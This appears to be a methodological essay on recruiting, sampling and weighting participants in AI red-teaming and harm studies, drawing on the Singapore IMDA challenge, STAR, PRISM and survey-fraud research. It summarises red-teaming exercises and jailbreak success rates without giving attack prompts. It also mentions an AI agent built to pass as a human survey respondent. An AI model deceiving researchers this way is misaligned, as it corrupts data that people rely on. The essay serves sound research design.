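Researchers can only count a harm in surveys or chat logs if somebody recognizes it. In a study that asks people to test a chatbot, somebody must also provoke the harm. If nobody involved would recognize the harm, or no tester would provoke it, the measured rate is zero, however many people take part.

The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) comes from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which ran the exercise. One participant asked a chatbot for a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners, convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use. The chatbot named the gambler Kok Wei, the drunk Siva and the drug user Razif. A Singaporean would probably recognize these as Chinese, Indian and Malay names and see three ethnic stereotypes that a rater in Ohio might miss.

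One solution is purposive recruitment, which means choosing participants for who they are or what they know instead of drawing them at random.

### Matching attackers and raters to the group

*STAR* reports a January 2024 study in which Google researchers recruited members of targeted groups and compared them with outsiders. The model they tested is unnamed and surely out of date, but few studies have made this comparison so directly.

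The researchers built each red-teamer's instructions from up to five parts: a rule to break, how hard to push, a kind of use to imitate, a topic the person chose, and sometimes a group to target. The groups came from four ethnic labels, three gender labels and eight combinations of the two, such as Black women. Choosing the groups at random kept the red-teamers from all targeting the same few.

The study collected 8,360 conversations, but its participant counts are inconsistent. One passage lists 227 red-teamers and 308 raters, while another lists 313 participants, of whom 286 red-teamed and 225 rated.

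STAR's instructions directed people's effort. In a comparison of similar-sized samples, gender and racial bias, mostly about women, was the theme of 25% of STAR's conversations and 4% of those from Anthropic's crowdworkers. But advice and recommendations made up only 1% of STAR's conversations, compared with 30% of the real conversations that users had flagged as undesirable. Instructions like these spread effort evenly over the harms their writers thought of, and can miss other harms.

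For hate speech and stereotypes, half the attacks on each group came from its members and half from outsiders. Two people then rated each conversation on a four-point scale, from "definitely" breaking the rule to "definitely not". If their ratings differed by at least two points, an arbitrator read both explanations and added a third rating. The researchers kept all three ratings. They wanted every rater to belong to the targeted group, but outsiders rated 38% of these conversations, so the researchers could compare members' ratings with outsiders'.

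| | Members of the group | Outsiders | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that broke the targeted rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
| Attacks that broke any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |
| Raters who saw hate speech | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
| Raters who saw stereotyping | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Raters who saw either, pooled | 45% | 39% | 0.01 |

Belonging to the group a harm concerns seems to have helped people recognize that harm, at least for hate speech, but there is no clear sign that it helped them get chatbots to produce the harm.

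The size of the effect on raters is uncertain. The paper's table gives 39% for outsiders, which is 6 points from the rate for members, but its text gives 30%, which would make the gap 15 points. Even the 39% looks wrong, because it combines two rates that are both 41%. If those two rates are right, the gap is about 4 points. Members and outsiders may also have rated different conversations. The researchers couldn't recruit as many non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men as they wanted, so outsiders might have rated more of the conversations about those groups.

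Members more often flagged indirect references and flattering stereotypes, while outsiders more often objected when the chatbot didn't challenge a user's offensive remark. Replacing one kind of rater with the other would therefore change which harms a study finds, as well as how many.

Arbitration helped explain the disagreements but didn't remove them. Agreement was moderate, much as it was among the people who reviewed Anthropic's crowdworker attacks. Some raters thought a fictional story containing a stereotype broke the rule, and others didn't. Recruiting more raters from the targeted group wouldn't settle the question, because the rule is unclear.

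The model was not significantly more likely to produce hate or stereotypes about any one race or gender, but combining the race and gender labels showed that it was more likely to do so about some groups of non-White women. The study still had gaps, since all the participants lived in the United States and attacked the model only in English, and just 1% were 65 or older.

### How much raters' backgrounds matter

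*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire et al., 2026) found that raters' backgrounds explained little of the variation in their harm ratings. The study recruited 100 people through Prolific, an online research platform, and each person rated the harmfulness of the same 150 requests from 0 to 100. Features of the requests explained 27% of the variance in the ratings. Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 30 points, 2.3% of the variance would correspond to differences of about 4.6 points.

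People who had experienced more online abuse tended to give higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people tended to give lower ones. Race and ethnicity didn't predict ratings on their own, but they slightly changed how much weight people gave to harm to children. Li and colleagues note that most of the variation was between requests, which limited how much people's traits could explain. But they had deliberately chosen mostly borderline requests, which leave more room for disagreement.

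This is consistent with STAR, which asked people about attacks on their own group, whereas most requests in PluriHarms presumably had nothing to do with the rater's identity. A company could use almost any careful rater to judge a request for bomb instructions and still need Black raters to judge a joke about Black people.

Groups can differ in how harmful they rate content even when it isn't about them. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, non-White raters gave higher harm scores than White raters. The difference was small, and it barely changed when the researchers removed 200 items that depicted race or nationality.

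Some apparent differences in values may be misunderstandings of the task. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reanalysed 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by 123 people. Some raters had judged the whole conversation when they should have judged only the chatbot's last reply. If one group misread the instructions more often, it would look more sensitive to harm than it was. A short test of whether raters understood the task would help to distinguish misunderstandings from real differences in values.

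Recent projects still rely on very few raters. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a safety benchmark covering several countries, asks raters to judge each reply by the laws and customs of the place concerned. This is a sensible way to catch local harms, but the benchmark had only 12 Indian raters, four each for Tamil, Hindi and Indian English. If 30% of Tamil speakers would call a reply unsafe, there is a 24% chance that none of four randomly chosen speakers would.

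*Paved with True Intents* (2026) used six university students to label requests that were hard for automatic classifiers to judge. The researchers sorted the requests by how harmful the classifiers rated them and gave each student a different part of the range. The students had only 30 practice requests in common, so the other labels cannot distinguish a strict student from a more harmful set of requests.

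### The burden on participants

Asking people to provoke prejudice against their own group may hurt them. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Sieun Kim and colleagues studied 20 South Koreans from universities outside the Seoul area, which are known by the derogatory word *jibangdae*. The researchers advertised in two online communities, and 117 people expressed interest. Applicants had to describe negative experiences connected with the stereotype, and the researchers excluded seven who showed signs of trauma.

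Participants spent up to 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, express the stereotype. Of their 82 attempts, 52 succeeded, 14 were ambiguous and 16 failed. The success rate was 63%, or 76% excluding the ambiguous attempts.

The participants judged their own results. Those who were more sensitive to bias recorded more successes (a correlation of 0.49), perhaps because they were better attackers or because they counted more replies as harmful. Participants drew on their own experiences of discrimination and believed outsiders couldn't have asked such good questions, but the study had no outsiders to compare them with. STAR compared insiders with outsiders for other groups and found no clear advantage for insiders.

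The burden was considerable for such a short task. Kim and colleagues surveyed participants before and after it. Distress rose by 1.08 standard deviations of the individual changes, and negative feelings by about 1.0. Participants also became more conscious of the stigma (0.71) and thought less well of their group (0.47). One said that when the AI spoke, it felt as if the whole world was speaking. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support.

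The researchers report that individual self-esteem stayed stable, but 20 people are too few to establish that. Average self-esteem fell by about 0.27 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from a fall of 0.72 to a rise of 0.18, so the results are compatible with a moderate loss.

Most participants were still positive about taking part, and 14 wanted more time. Some felt proud of turning a painful experience into something useful. The researchers suggest rewarding participants for finding good replies as well as harmful ones, which might make the work less distressing.

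Nobody followed up with the participants, so their distress may have passed within hours or lasted for weeks. They might have been just as distressed by provoking insults against a group other than their own. Excluding people with signs of trauma was clearly right, but it probably made the average burden look smaller than it is across the whole group. It may also have removed people who would have recognized harms the others missed.

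### Nine countries and their languages

The Singapore exercise recruited mainly through institutions. In November 2024, IMDA and Humane Intelligence, the nonprofit that helped run the NIST pilot, brought together 54 people from China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. A partner institute in each country helped choose them. IMDA describes them as experts, mostly from outside AI, in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies. Japan's six participants may have been an exception. A University of Tokyo notice (2024) says they came from two universities, a national language-model research centre, the country's AI safety institute and a deep-learning association.

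Participants tested four models for cultural bias, including Claude 3.5 and a version of Llama 3.1, which newer models have since replaced. They worked in English and a regional language, and had to imitate ordinary users instead of attacking the chatbot. They flagged responses they thought were biased, and an annotator accepted or rejected each flag. In December, 308 people from seven of the countries took part in an online version.

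| | Responses flagged | Accepted as biased | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person, English | 829 | 408 | 49.2% |
| In person, regional languages | 1,380 | 927 | 67.2% |
| Online, all languages | 3,104 | 1,887 | 60.8% |

The last column, which IMDA calls a success rate, is the percentage of flagged responses that annotators accepted as biased. It doesn't measure how often the chatbots gave biased responses, because it leaves out every response that nobody flagged. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 responses in each of two languages. In English, participants flag 200 and annotators accept 98. In the other language, participants flag 100 and annotators accept 67. The success rate is 49% in English and 67% in the other language, even though the chatbot gave more biased responses in English.

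Staff connected with IMDA scored the English responses, and one annotator from each country scored those in regional languages. A more lenient English panel could also have produced the same gap. IMDA acknowledges that participants' language skills affected the results and treats the results as indicative.

The report compares individual languages in words, without numbers. It describes success rates as relatively high in Korean, Malay, Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese, and says that safety was significantly worse than in English in every language except Mandarin and Hindi. That would include Japanese, which isn't among the languages listed as having high rates. Elsewhere, IMDA uses the variation between countries and languages to show how subjective the annotators' task was. These differences can't be good evidence about the chatbots until someone separates out the annotators' effect on the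 results.

The exercise was much better at finding kinds of harm. The organizers started from a well-known American bias test with nine categories, then asked participants which biases mattered most in their own countries. Indian participants chose caste, and participants from five countries ranked prejudice between regions among their top three concerns, neither of which the test covers. Vietnamese participants worried about bias against the young, because their society gives older people more respect.

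IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a follow-up with over 80 participants from 14 Asian countries. The follow-up tested whether AI applications leak data, so it can't show whether cultural bias has fallen since 2024.

### Diversity and representativeness

Kennedy and colleagues, some of whom helped to organize the Singapore exercise, argue for recruiting widely, in answer to the criticism that companies' own red teams are too alike and favour categories of harm invented by developers over those that users would name. The lists of local biases from the Singapore exercise support their argument. The usual objection, that a success rate from hand-picked participants doesn't apply to anyone else, is true but only matters if someone uses the exercise to estimate a rate.

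To discover harms, a study needs a diverse sample, with enough different kinds of people that somebody will find each one. If the study also aims to make estimates about a target population, its sample must be representative, which means it resembles that population in whatever affects the result.

Suppose only members of a group making up 1% of users would both provoke and recognize a certain harm, and each has a 30% chance of doing so in one session, independently of the others. A random sample of 100 users has a 26% chance of finding it. Ten members of the group have a 97% chance, and a random sample would need nearly 1,200 users to match that.

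On average, 30% of the same ten people would find the harm, compared with 0.3% of all users. Applying their rate to the public would therefore overestimate how many users find the harm by a factor of 100.

A sample can be diverse in one respect and uniform in others. The six students in *Paved with True Intents* came from North America, Europe and Asia, but all were about 20 to 25 and had studied language processing. They might well miss a harm that mainly affects pensioners.

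Choosing people by nationality has the same weakness. South Korea's experts in Singapore listed gender, geography and physical appearance as their main concerns. They didn't list university background, although Kim and colleagues cite a 2019 survey that ranked discrimination based on it as the most severe in the country. Perhaps the experts considered it part of geography. But people chosen through leading institutions may be less likely to have gone to a regional university (*jibangdae*), and so less likely to think of this discrimination.

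## How to draw and weight a better sample

Hand-picked testers can discover a harm, but to estimate how common it is, a researcher has to know how the participants differ from everyone else. That is much easier to plan for before recruitment than to work out afterwards.

### The question and the population

A study should begin with one sentence stating what it will measure, in which people and under what conditions. For example, it might measure "the share of American chatbot users who followed harmful medical advice from a chatbot last year" or "the share of people trying to jailbreak this model who succeed within 20 attempts".

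Even a good sample can't measure harm if researchers ask the wrong question. In June 2026, Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 Americans from a randomly selected panel. It found that 39% thought chatbots did more to hurt than to help people who use them for loneliness, while 19% thought they did more to help. These are sound estimates of public opinion, but they don't show how many lonely people chatbots have harmed.

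The population being studied also determines which totals the sample should match. According to Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT*, 61% of Americans aged 18 to 29 used ChatGPT in early 2026, compared with 19% of those 65 and over. Weighting a study of ChatGPT users to census age totals would therefore give the oldest users about three times too much weight relative to the youngest.

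### Panels, quotas and usage logs

A probability panel is a group of people that a research organisation chooses at random and can survey repeatedly. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Methodology*, describe the one behind Pew's February 2026 survey on AI. Pew mails letters and a small payment to randomly chosen addresses from a Postal Service list that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. In each household, the adult with the next birthday takes part. Members can answer by phone. This matters for studying first-time users because people who avoid the internet have probably never used a chatbot.

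The weakness of Pew's panel is nonresponse. In February, 87% of invited panel members completed the survey, but the response rate was only 3% after counting everyone who ignored the original recruitment letters or left the panel. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) reports almost the same rates for the June survey, 86% and 3%. Weights can correct for differences in age or education between people who respond and people who don't, but probably not for a dislike of surveys.

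Panels are also expensive. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on threats to polling puts the average payment at $11 per survey. If 2% of adults have tried to jailbreak a chatbot, finding 100 of them would take 5,000 interviews and $55,000 in payments alone.

In a quota sample, the researcher decides how many people of each kind to include, such as 30 women over 65, and accepts volunteers until every quota is full. This is quick and cheap, but the women over 65 who join may use chatbots far more than others their age. Other matched samples of volunteers have the same problem.

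A chatbot company can sample from its own usage logs, which list accounts and record what people did, so it doesn't have to rely on their memories. But the logs cover only one product, some people have several accounts, and someone who attacks an openly available model on their own computer leaves no record with any company. The company would still have to contact users to find out what happened after a conversation, and most would probably ignore the message.

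### Rare groups and the attempt budget

Stratifying means dividing the frame into groups and sampling each one separately. For a jailbreak study, it is most useful to group people by chatbot use and jailbreaking practice. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* gives a national total for use, but there is no such total for practice, so researchers have to ask participants about it. A question about behaviour, such as how many times someone tried to get round a refusal in the past year, is easier to interpret than a self-rating from 1 to 10.

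Researchers can then oversample a rare group, which means giving its members a higher chance of selection. Suppose a company has a million active accounts, 10,000 of which show repeated refusals. It invites 500 accounts from those 10,000 and 500 from the rest. Everyone replies, and some report harm.

| | Accounts | Invited | Accounts each person stands for | Report harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated refusals | 10,000 | 500 | 20 | 50 |
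| All others | 990,000 | 500 | 1,980 | 5 |

The raw rate is 55 out of 1,000, or 5.5%. Counting each person as the number of accounts they stand for gives

(50 × 20 + 5 × 1,980) ÷ 1,000,000 = 1.09%

A simple random sample of 1,000 accounts would have included only about ten with repeated refusals, too few to say anything about them.

Grouping accounts by their logs will put some people in the wrong group. For example, a skilled attacker whom the filters rarely refuse would be counted among "all others". Such errors make the estimate less precise, because each of these attackers in the sample represents 1,980 accounts, but they don't bias it, because every account still had a known chance of selection.

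Researchers should also set the number of attempts per person before the study starts. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, beginners gave up after 3 attempts and motivated people after 50, and 15% of the population succeeded at least once. If everyone had to make exactly 20 attempts, about 40% would succeed. The 40% figure is better for comparing chatbots, though only the 15% reflects what people do when they can stop whenever they like. A study with 20 attempts per person can also report the success rate after 1, 5 or 10 attempts, but not after 50.

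### False and automated answers

Lying to opt-in panels can pay well. Pew's *Q&A* calculates that someone with five fake accounts, each completing 200 one-dollar surveys a day, could earn $30,000 a month. Someone cheating on Pew's own panel, where members have one account and take fewer than two surveys a month, could earn about $22. Pew has an interest in this comparison, but the incentives do differ.

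Researchers disagree about how often AI already answers surveys. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, warned that language models put online surveys as a whole at risk, and built an AI agent whose answers passed for a person's. The agent showed that automated fraud was possible but didn't show that it was common. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, objected that an agent able to pass one survey would still need a believable account history to stay on a well-run panel. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply. One of the reply's co-authors works for Prolific, the online research platform, and another used to advise it.

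Estimates of how many survey responses involve AI also seem to conflict. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people in July and August 2025 and looked for signs of AI help, such as pasted text. They suspected it in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk, but could not confirm it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a Prolific-funded study that flagged as AI-written fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and 16% of 400 responses on Mechanical Turk.

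Much of the difference probably comes from what the studies counted. Xu and Malkin counted anyone who had AI help with even one written answer, and they found no agents filling in surveys on their own. The Prolific study was mainly about chatbots completing whole surveys. Its detector caught all 125 test surveys that the researchers had chatbots complete, but Prolific hasn't let outsiders check it, and an agent designed to avoid detection might evade it. Both studies suggest that Mechanical Turk is a poor place to recruit.

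Many false answers still come from people. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that the researcher Litman found that apparent bots were people abroad who spoke little English and wanted the payment. Some of them bought and sold Mechanical Turk worker IDs.

Fraudulent responses can be concentrated in the groups that matter most to a study. In 2025, the Bible Society reported, based on a YouGov opt-in poll, that monthly churchgoing in England and Wales had risen from 8% to 12% since 2018, with a rise among the young. NatCen's *No revival in sight* reports that in a survey of randomly chosen British households, weekly attendance at Christian services fell from 8% of adults in 2018 to 5% in 2024. According to Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses*, YouGov later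 found unusually many fraudulent respondents in certain groups that the survey had emphasised. Weighting can't correct this, and if the group is underrepresented, weighting increases the influence of its fraudulent responses.

Participants in a jailbreak study might paste in attacks written by AI, in which case the study would partly measure the AI's skill. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes and including questions designed to expose AI use. They also asked 50 Prolific participants not to use AI, and apparently none did. This is weak evidence that asking works, because AI use on Prolific was already low and zero out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to 6%. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected AI use but made the data worse.

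### A census-matched study: PRISM

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) shows how hard it is to match even a few characteristics. It included British and American samples that were supposed to match the census on age, gender and ethnicity. In late 2023, 1,500 people from Prolific completed a survey, and 1,396 of them went on to talk to language models and rate the replies. The project measured preferences, not harm or jailbreak success, and all 21 models are now out of date.

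The researchers planned 300 places in each country but ended up with 341 British and 386 American participants, because cyberattacks had interrupted some people, who returned to finish after others had taken their places. Prolific matched each characteristic separately, so a sample could have the right numbers of women and of over-65s but too few women over 65. It also gave places that were slow to fill, such as those for the over-65s, to other groups.

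Kirk and colleagues then selected a better-balanced subset, keeping 243 of 283 eligible British participants and 230 of 297 Americans. Some groups' shares still differed from the census by up to about 7 percentage points. The British sample had too few people over 65, and the American one had too many White people. The researchers also couldn't select people who were missing from the original pool, such as Asian women aged 45 to 54. They point out that discarding participants to match the census makes the sample less representative on every characteristic they didn't match.

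More than three-quarters of PRISM's 1,500 participants had used a language model directly. Pew Research Center found that, as of 2024, only about a third of American adults had ever used a chatbot. The comparison is rough because the PRISM figure covers all countries, but the gap is very large. In a jailbreak study, this difference in chatbot experience would probably matter more than any remaining mismatch in ethnicity.

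Who was sampled affected the results even in a study of preferences. Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew groups from the American sample and picked the model each group rated highest. The models picked by groups of 100 men tended to suit the full sample less well than those picked by groups of 100 drawn from everyone. Even among random groups of 100, the order of the top ten models varied a lot.

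### Post-stratification and the 100-person study

Post-stratification corrects a sample after the fact. The researcher divides participants into cells, such as "uses chatbots weekly, has never tried a jailbreak", and weights each cell's average by its share of the target population:

estimate = Σ (population share of cell × average result in cell)

Equivalently, each person gets a weight equal to their cell's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Here are the weights for the earlier study of 80 motivated people and 20 beginners, drawn from a population that is 10% motivated:

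| | Motivated | Beginners |
|---|---|---|
| Share of population | 10% | 90% |
| Share of sample | 80% | 20% |
| Weight | 0.125 | 4.5 |
| Succeed at least once | almost 100% | 5.9% |

The unweighted participant success rate is 81%. The weighted rate is 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 5.9%, or 15.3%, the same as in the full population.

Removing the bias makes the estimate much less precise. If results are independent and have the same variance σ² in every cell, a weighted average has variance σ² × Σw² ÷ (Σw)². A simple random sample of *n* people has variance σ² ÷ n. Setting the two equal gives Kish's effective sample size:

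n = (Σw)² ÷ Σw²

In the example, the weights add up to 100 and their squares to 406.25, so the 100 people give about as much precision as 25 equally weighted people. This loss comes from unequal weights and is separate from the design effect caused by one person making many attacks. Professional surveys lose much less. Judging by its margin of error, Pew's February sample of 5,119 was about as precise as a simple random sample of 3,750. To limit the loss, Gottfried and colleagues trimmed the most extreme 1% of weights at each end, which adds a little bias but improves precision.

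Kish's formula uses only the weights, so it gives the same effective sample size for every outcome. It understates the precision here, because nearly all the motivated people succeed and their results hardly vary. The estimate is about as precise as one from 58 randomly chosen people. Even so, each beginner who succeeds raises it by 4.5 percentage points, and there is a 30% chance that none of the 20 will succeed, in which case the estimate is 10%. With 90 beginners and 10 motivated people, the study would have cost the same and had about half the margin of error.

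The calculation assumes that, within each cell, people who took part and people who didn't would succeed at the same rate. Suppose the 20 beginners who answered the open call were unusually keen and made 10 attempts each instead of 3. About 18% of them would succeed, and the weighted estimate would be 26%. The true figure is 15%, but nothing in the data would reveal the error.

Weighting also assumes that the population shares are right, and nobody knows them for jailbreaking. If motivated people were 5% of those who try to jailbreak chatbots, the estimate would be 11%, and if they were 20%, it would be 25%. A study should report that range.

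### Many small cells

Three levels of chatbot use, three of practice, four age groups, two sexes and three levels of education make 216 cells. A study of 1,000 people would average fewer than five per cell, and some cells would be empty.

Multilevel regression with post-stratification replaces each cell's raw average with a prediction. A typical model is

log-odds of success in cell = overall level + effect of use + effect of practice + effect of age + …

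A multilevel model treats the effects of, say, the four age groups as draws from a common distribution, which pulls poorly measured effects towards the average. The last step, as before, is to multiply each predicted rate by the number of people in that cell of the population, add up the results and divide by the total population.

If the model also lets each cell differ from its prediction, a cell with *n* participants gets roughly

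n ÷ (n + k) × its own rate + k ÷ (n + k) × the prediction from its characteristics

Here *k* is the variance within cells divided by the variance that remains between them. Suppose *k* is 12, the prediction is 10%, and one of the four people in a cell succeeds. The cell's own rate is 25%, but its estimate is about 14%. If the cell had 60 people and the same rate, the estimate would be 22.5%.

This method could give PRISM an estimate for Asian women aged 45 to 54, based on other Asian women and other people that age. The estimate would depend on the assumption that the missing women follow the same pattern. The method also needs population counts for every combination of characteristics, and a census can't provide them when one of the characteristics is jailbreaking experience. It still assumes that participants resemble nonparticipants with the same characteristics.

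### Inverse-probability weighting

If *πᵢ* is person *i*'s chance of being in the sample and *yᵢ* is their result, the estimate is

Σ(yᵢ ÷ πᵢ) ÷ Σ(1 ÷ πᵢ)

Someone with a 1 in 20 chance of selection represents 20 people. The account example used this weighting, with probabilities that the company had set.

Researchers don't set the probability that someone volunteers, but they can estimate it by comparing the volunteers with a probability sample that answered the same questions. Suppose a reference survey of 1,000 people who have tried to jailbreak a chatbot includes 100 motivated people and 900 beginners, while an open call attracts 80 motivated people and 20 beginners. That is 0.8 volunteers for each motivated person in the survey and 0.022 for each beginner. Motivated people were therefore 36 times as likely to volunteer, so each beginner should get 36 times the weight. Dividing each group's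 share of the survey by its share of the volunteers gives the same ratio, with weights of 4.5 for beginners and 0.125 for motivated people. When there are many characteristics to compare, researchers can estimate the probabilities with a logistic regression instead.

Weighting volunteers by the inverse of their estimated chance of joining fails for people who had no chance of joining. If an open call appeared only on a forum for security researchers, no weight can make its volunteers represent people who have never heard of the forum. Volunteers with a very small estimated chance of joining are also a problem, because their weights are so large that a small error in the estimate changes the result a lot.

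### Sampling attackers without a list

The reference survey in that example would be very hard to carry out. There is no register of people who jailbreak chatbots, many of them use pseudonyms, and those with criminal aims have good reason to deny jailbreaking. A large probability survey could screen for them, but it would miss those who won't admit it and include some people who misread the question.

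Respondent-driven sampling recruits jailbreakers through their social ties. Researchers start with a few members of the community and give each a small number of coupons to pass to other jailbreakers they know. Those recruits get coupons to pass on too, and everyone is paid for taking part and for each person they recruit. People who know more jailbreakers are more likely to be offered a coupon, so each participant's weight is one divided by the number of jailbreakers they know.

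Suppose a sample includes 60 forum regulars who each know 50 others and 40 casual jailbreakers who each know 5. If each person's weight is 1 divided by the number of others they know, the regulars' weights add up to 60 ÷ 50, or 1.2, and the casual group's to 40 ÷ 5, or 8. Regulars are therefore 60% of the sample but an estimated 13% of the community. If 40% of regulars and 10% of casual jailbreakers succeed, the success rate is 28% before weighting and about 14% after.

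Respondent-driven sampling would improve on the snowball sample that Inie and colleagues used to find hobbyists, which wasn't weighted by how many contacts each person had. But it assumes that people pass recruitment coupons to their contacts at random, know roughly how many contacts they have, and belong to one connected network. Someone who jailbreaks alone can't receive a coupon. Paying people for recruits could also tempt them to invent some, which is easy online.

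Capture-recapture, which compares two overlapping lists and was described earlier for harmed users, could also estimate the number of attackers. If 400 people enter one jailbreaking competition, 300 enter another and 60 enter both, the estimate is 400 × 300 ÷ 60, or 2,000. This estimate leaves out attackers who would never enter a competition.

The estimate is too low when some people are keener to enter than others. Suppose the true number is 2,000, of whom 200 each have an 80% chance of entering any given competition and the other 1,800 each have a 10% chance. Each competition then attracts about 340 people, about 146 enter both, and the estimate is about 790. Entering under different usernames raises the estimate, because it hides some of the overlap. The result might still be useful as a rough total for weighting, but neither method would reveal much about criminals.

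### When an unrepresentative sample is good enough

Many researchers object that this effort is often unnecessary, because volunteers and random samples tend to give similar results. They have some good evidence, including survey experiments that found much the same effects in opt-in samples as in probability-based polls. Pew's *Q&A* also accepts that the two kinds of poll may agree on a question such as presidential approval among all adults, but it says that opt-in polls go wrong for young adults and for relatively rare behaviours.

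Biobanks, which collect health data from huge numbers of volunteers, give more mixed results. In the American biobank All of Us, most risk factors for death have effects in the same direction as in a government health survey that samples at random, but the effects often differ in size. A cancer diagnosis nearly triples the risk of death in the biobank and raises it by about a quarter in the survey. All of Us recruits partly through hospitals and clinics, so its participants with cancer may be sicker than most people who have had a diagnosis. Death rates differ even more. Among people over 80, the biobank's rate is less than a fifth of the survey's, though missing death records may explain part of the gap.

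A simple formula shows when the objection holds. If a group makes up a share *s* of the sample and *w* of the population, and there are only two groups, then

bias = (s − w) × (difference between the groups' results)

Bias disappears if the sample has the same mix of groups as the population or if the groups have the same result. In the 100-person study, motivated people are 80% of the sample and 10% of the population, and their success rate is 94 percentage points higher than the beginners'. The bias is (0.8 − 0.1) × 94, or about 66 points.

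The same formula applies to comparisons between chatbots. If chatbot B cuts the success rate by 5 points for everyone, the sample estimates that effect without bias. But if B cuts it by 15 points for motivated people and 5 for beginners, the sample gives an estimate of 13 points when the true figure is 6. B is still correctly ranked as safer, but the estimate of its advantage is more than twice the true figure.

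The objection therefore holds for many comparisons, but not for rates that depend on a small part of the population, as the rates of jailbreak success and serious harm seem to.

### What a study should report

Feffer and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret red-teaming results without the instructions behind them, although some organisations withhold theirs to prevent misuse. Readers need other details as well:

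- the exact question, the target population, the sampling frame and the dates
- how many people the study invited, how many started and finished, and how it screened and paid them
- each person's chatbot use and jailbreaking practice, with the number of people in each group
- the instructions, the budget of attempts or time, the model version and any changes to its safeguards
- what counted as success or harm, and who judged it
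- attempts and successes for each anonymous participant, including those who never succeeded
- results before and after weighting, the source of the population totals and the effective sample size
- checks for false or AI-written answers, and how many people they removed
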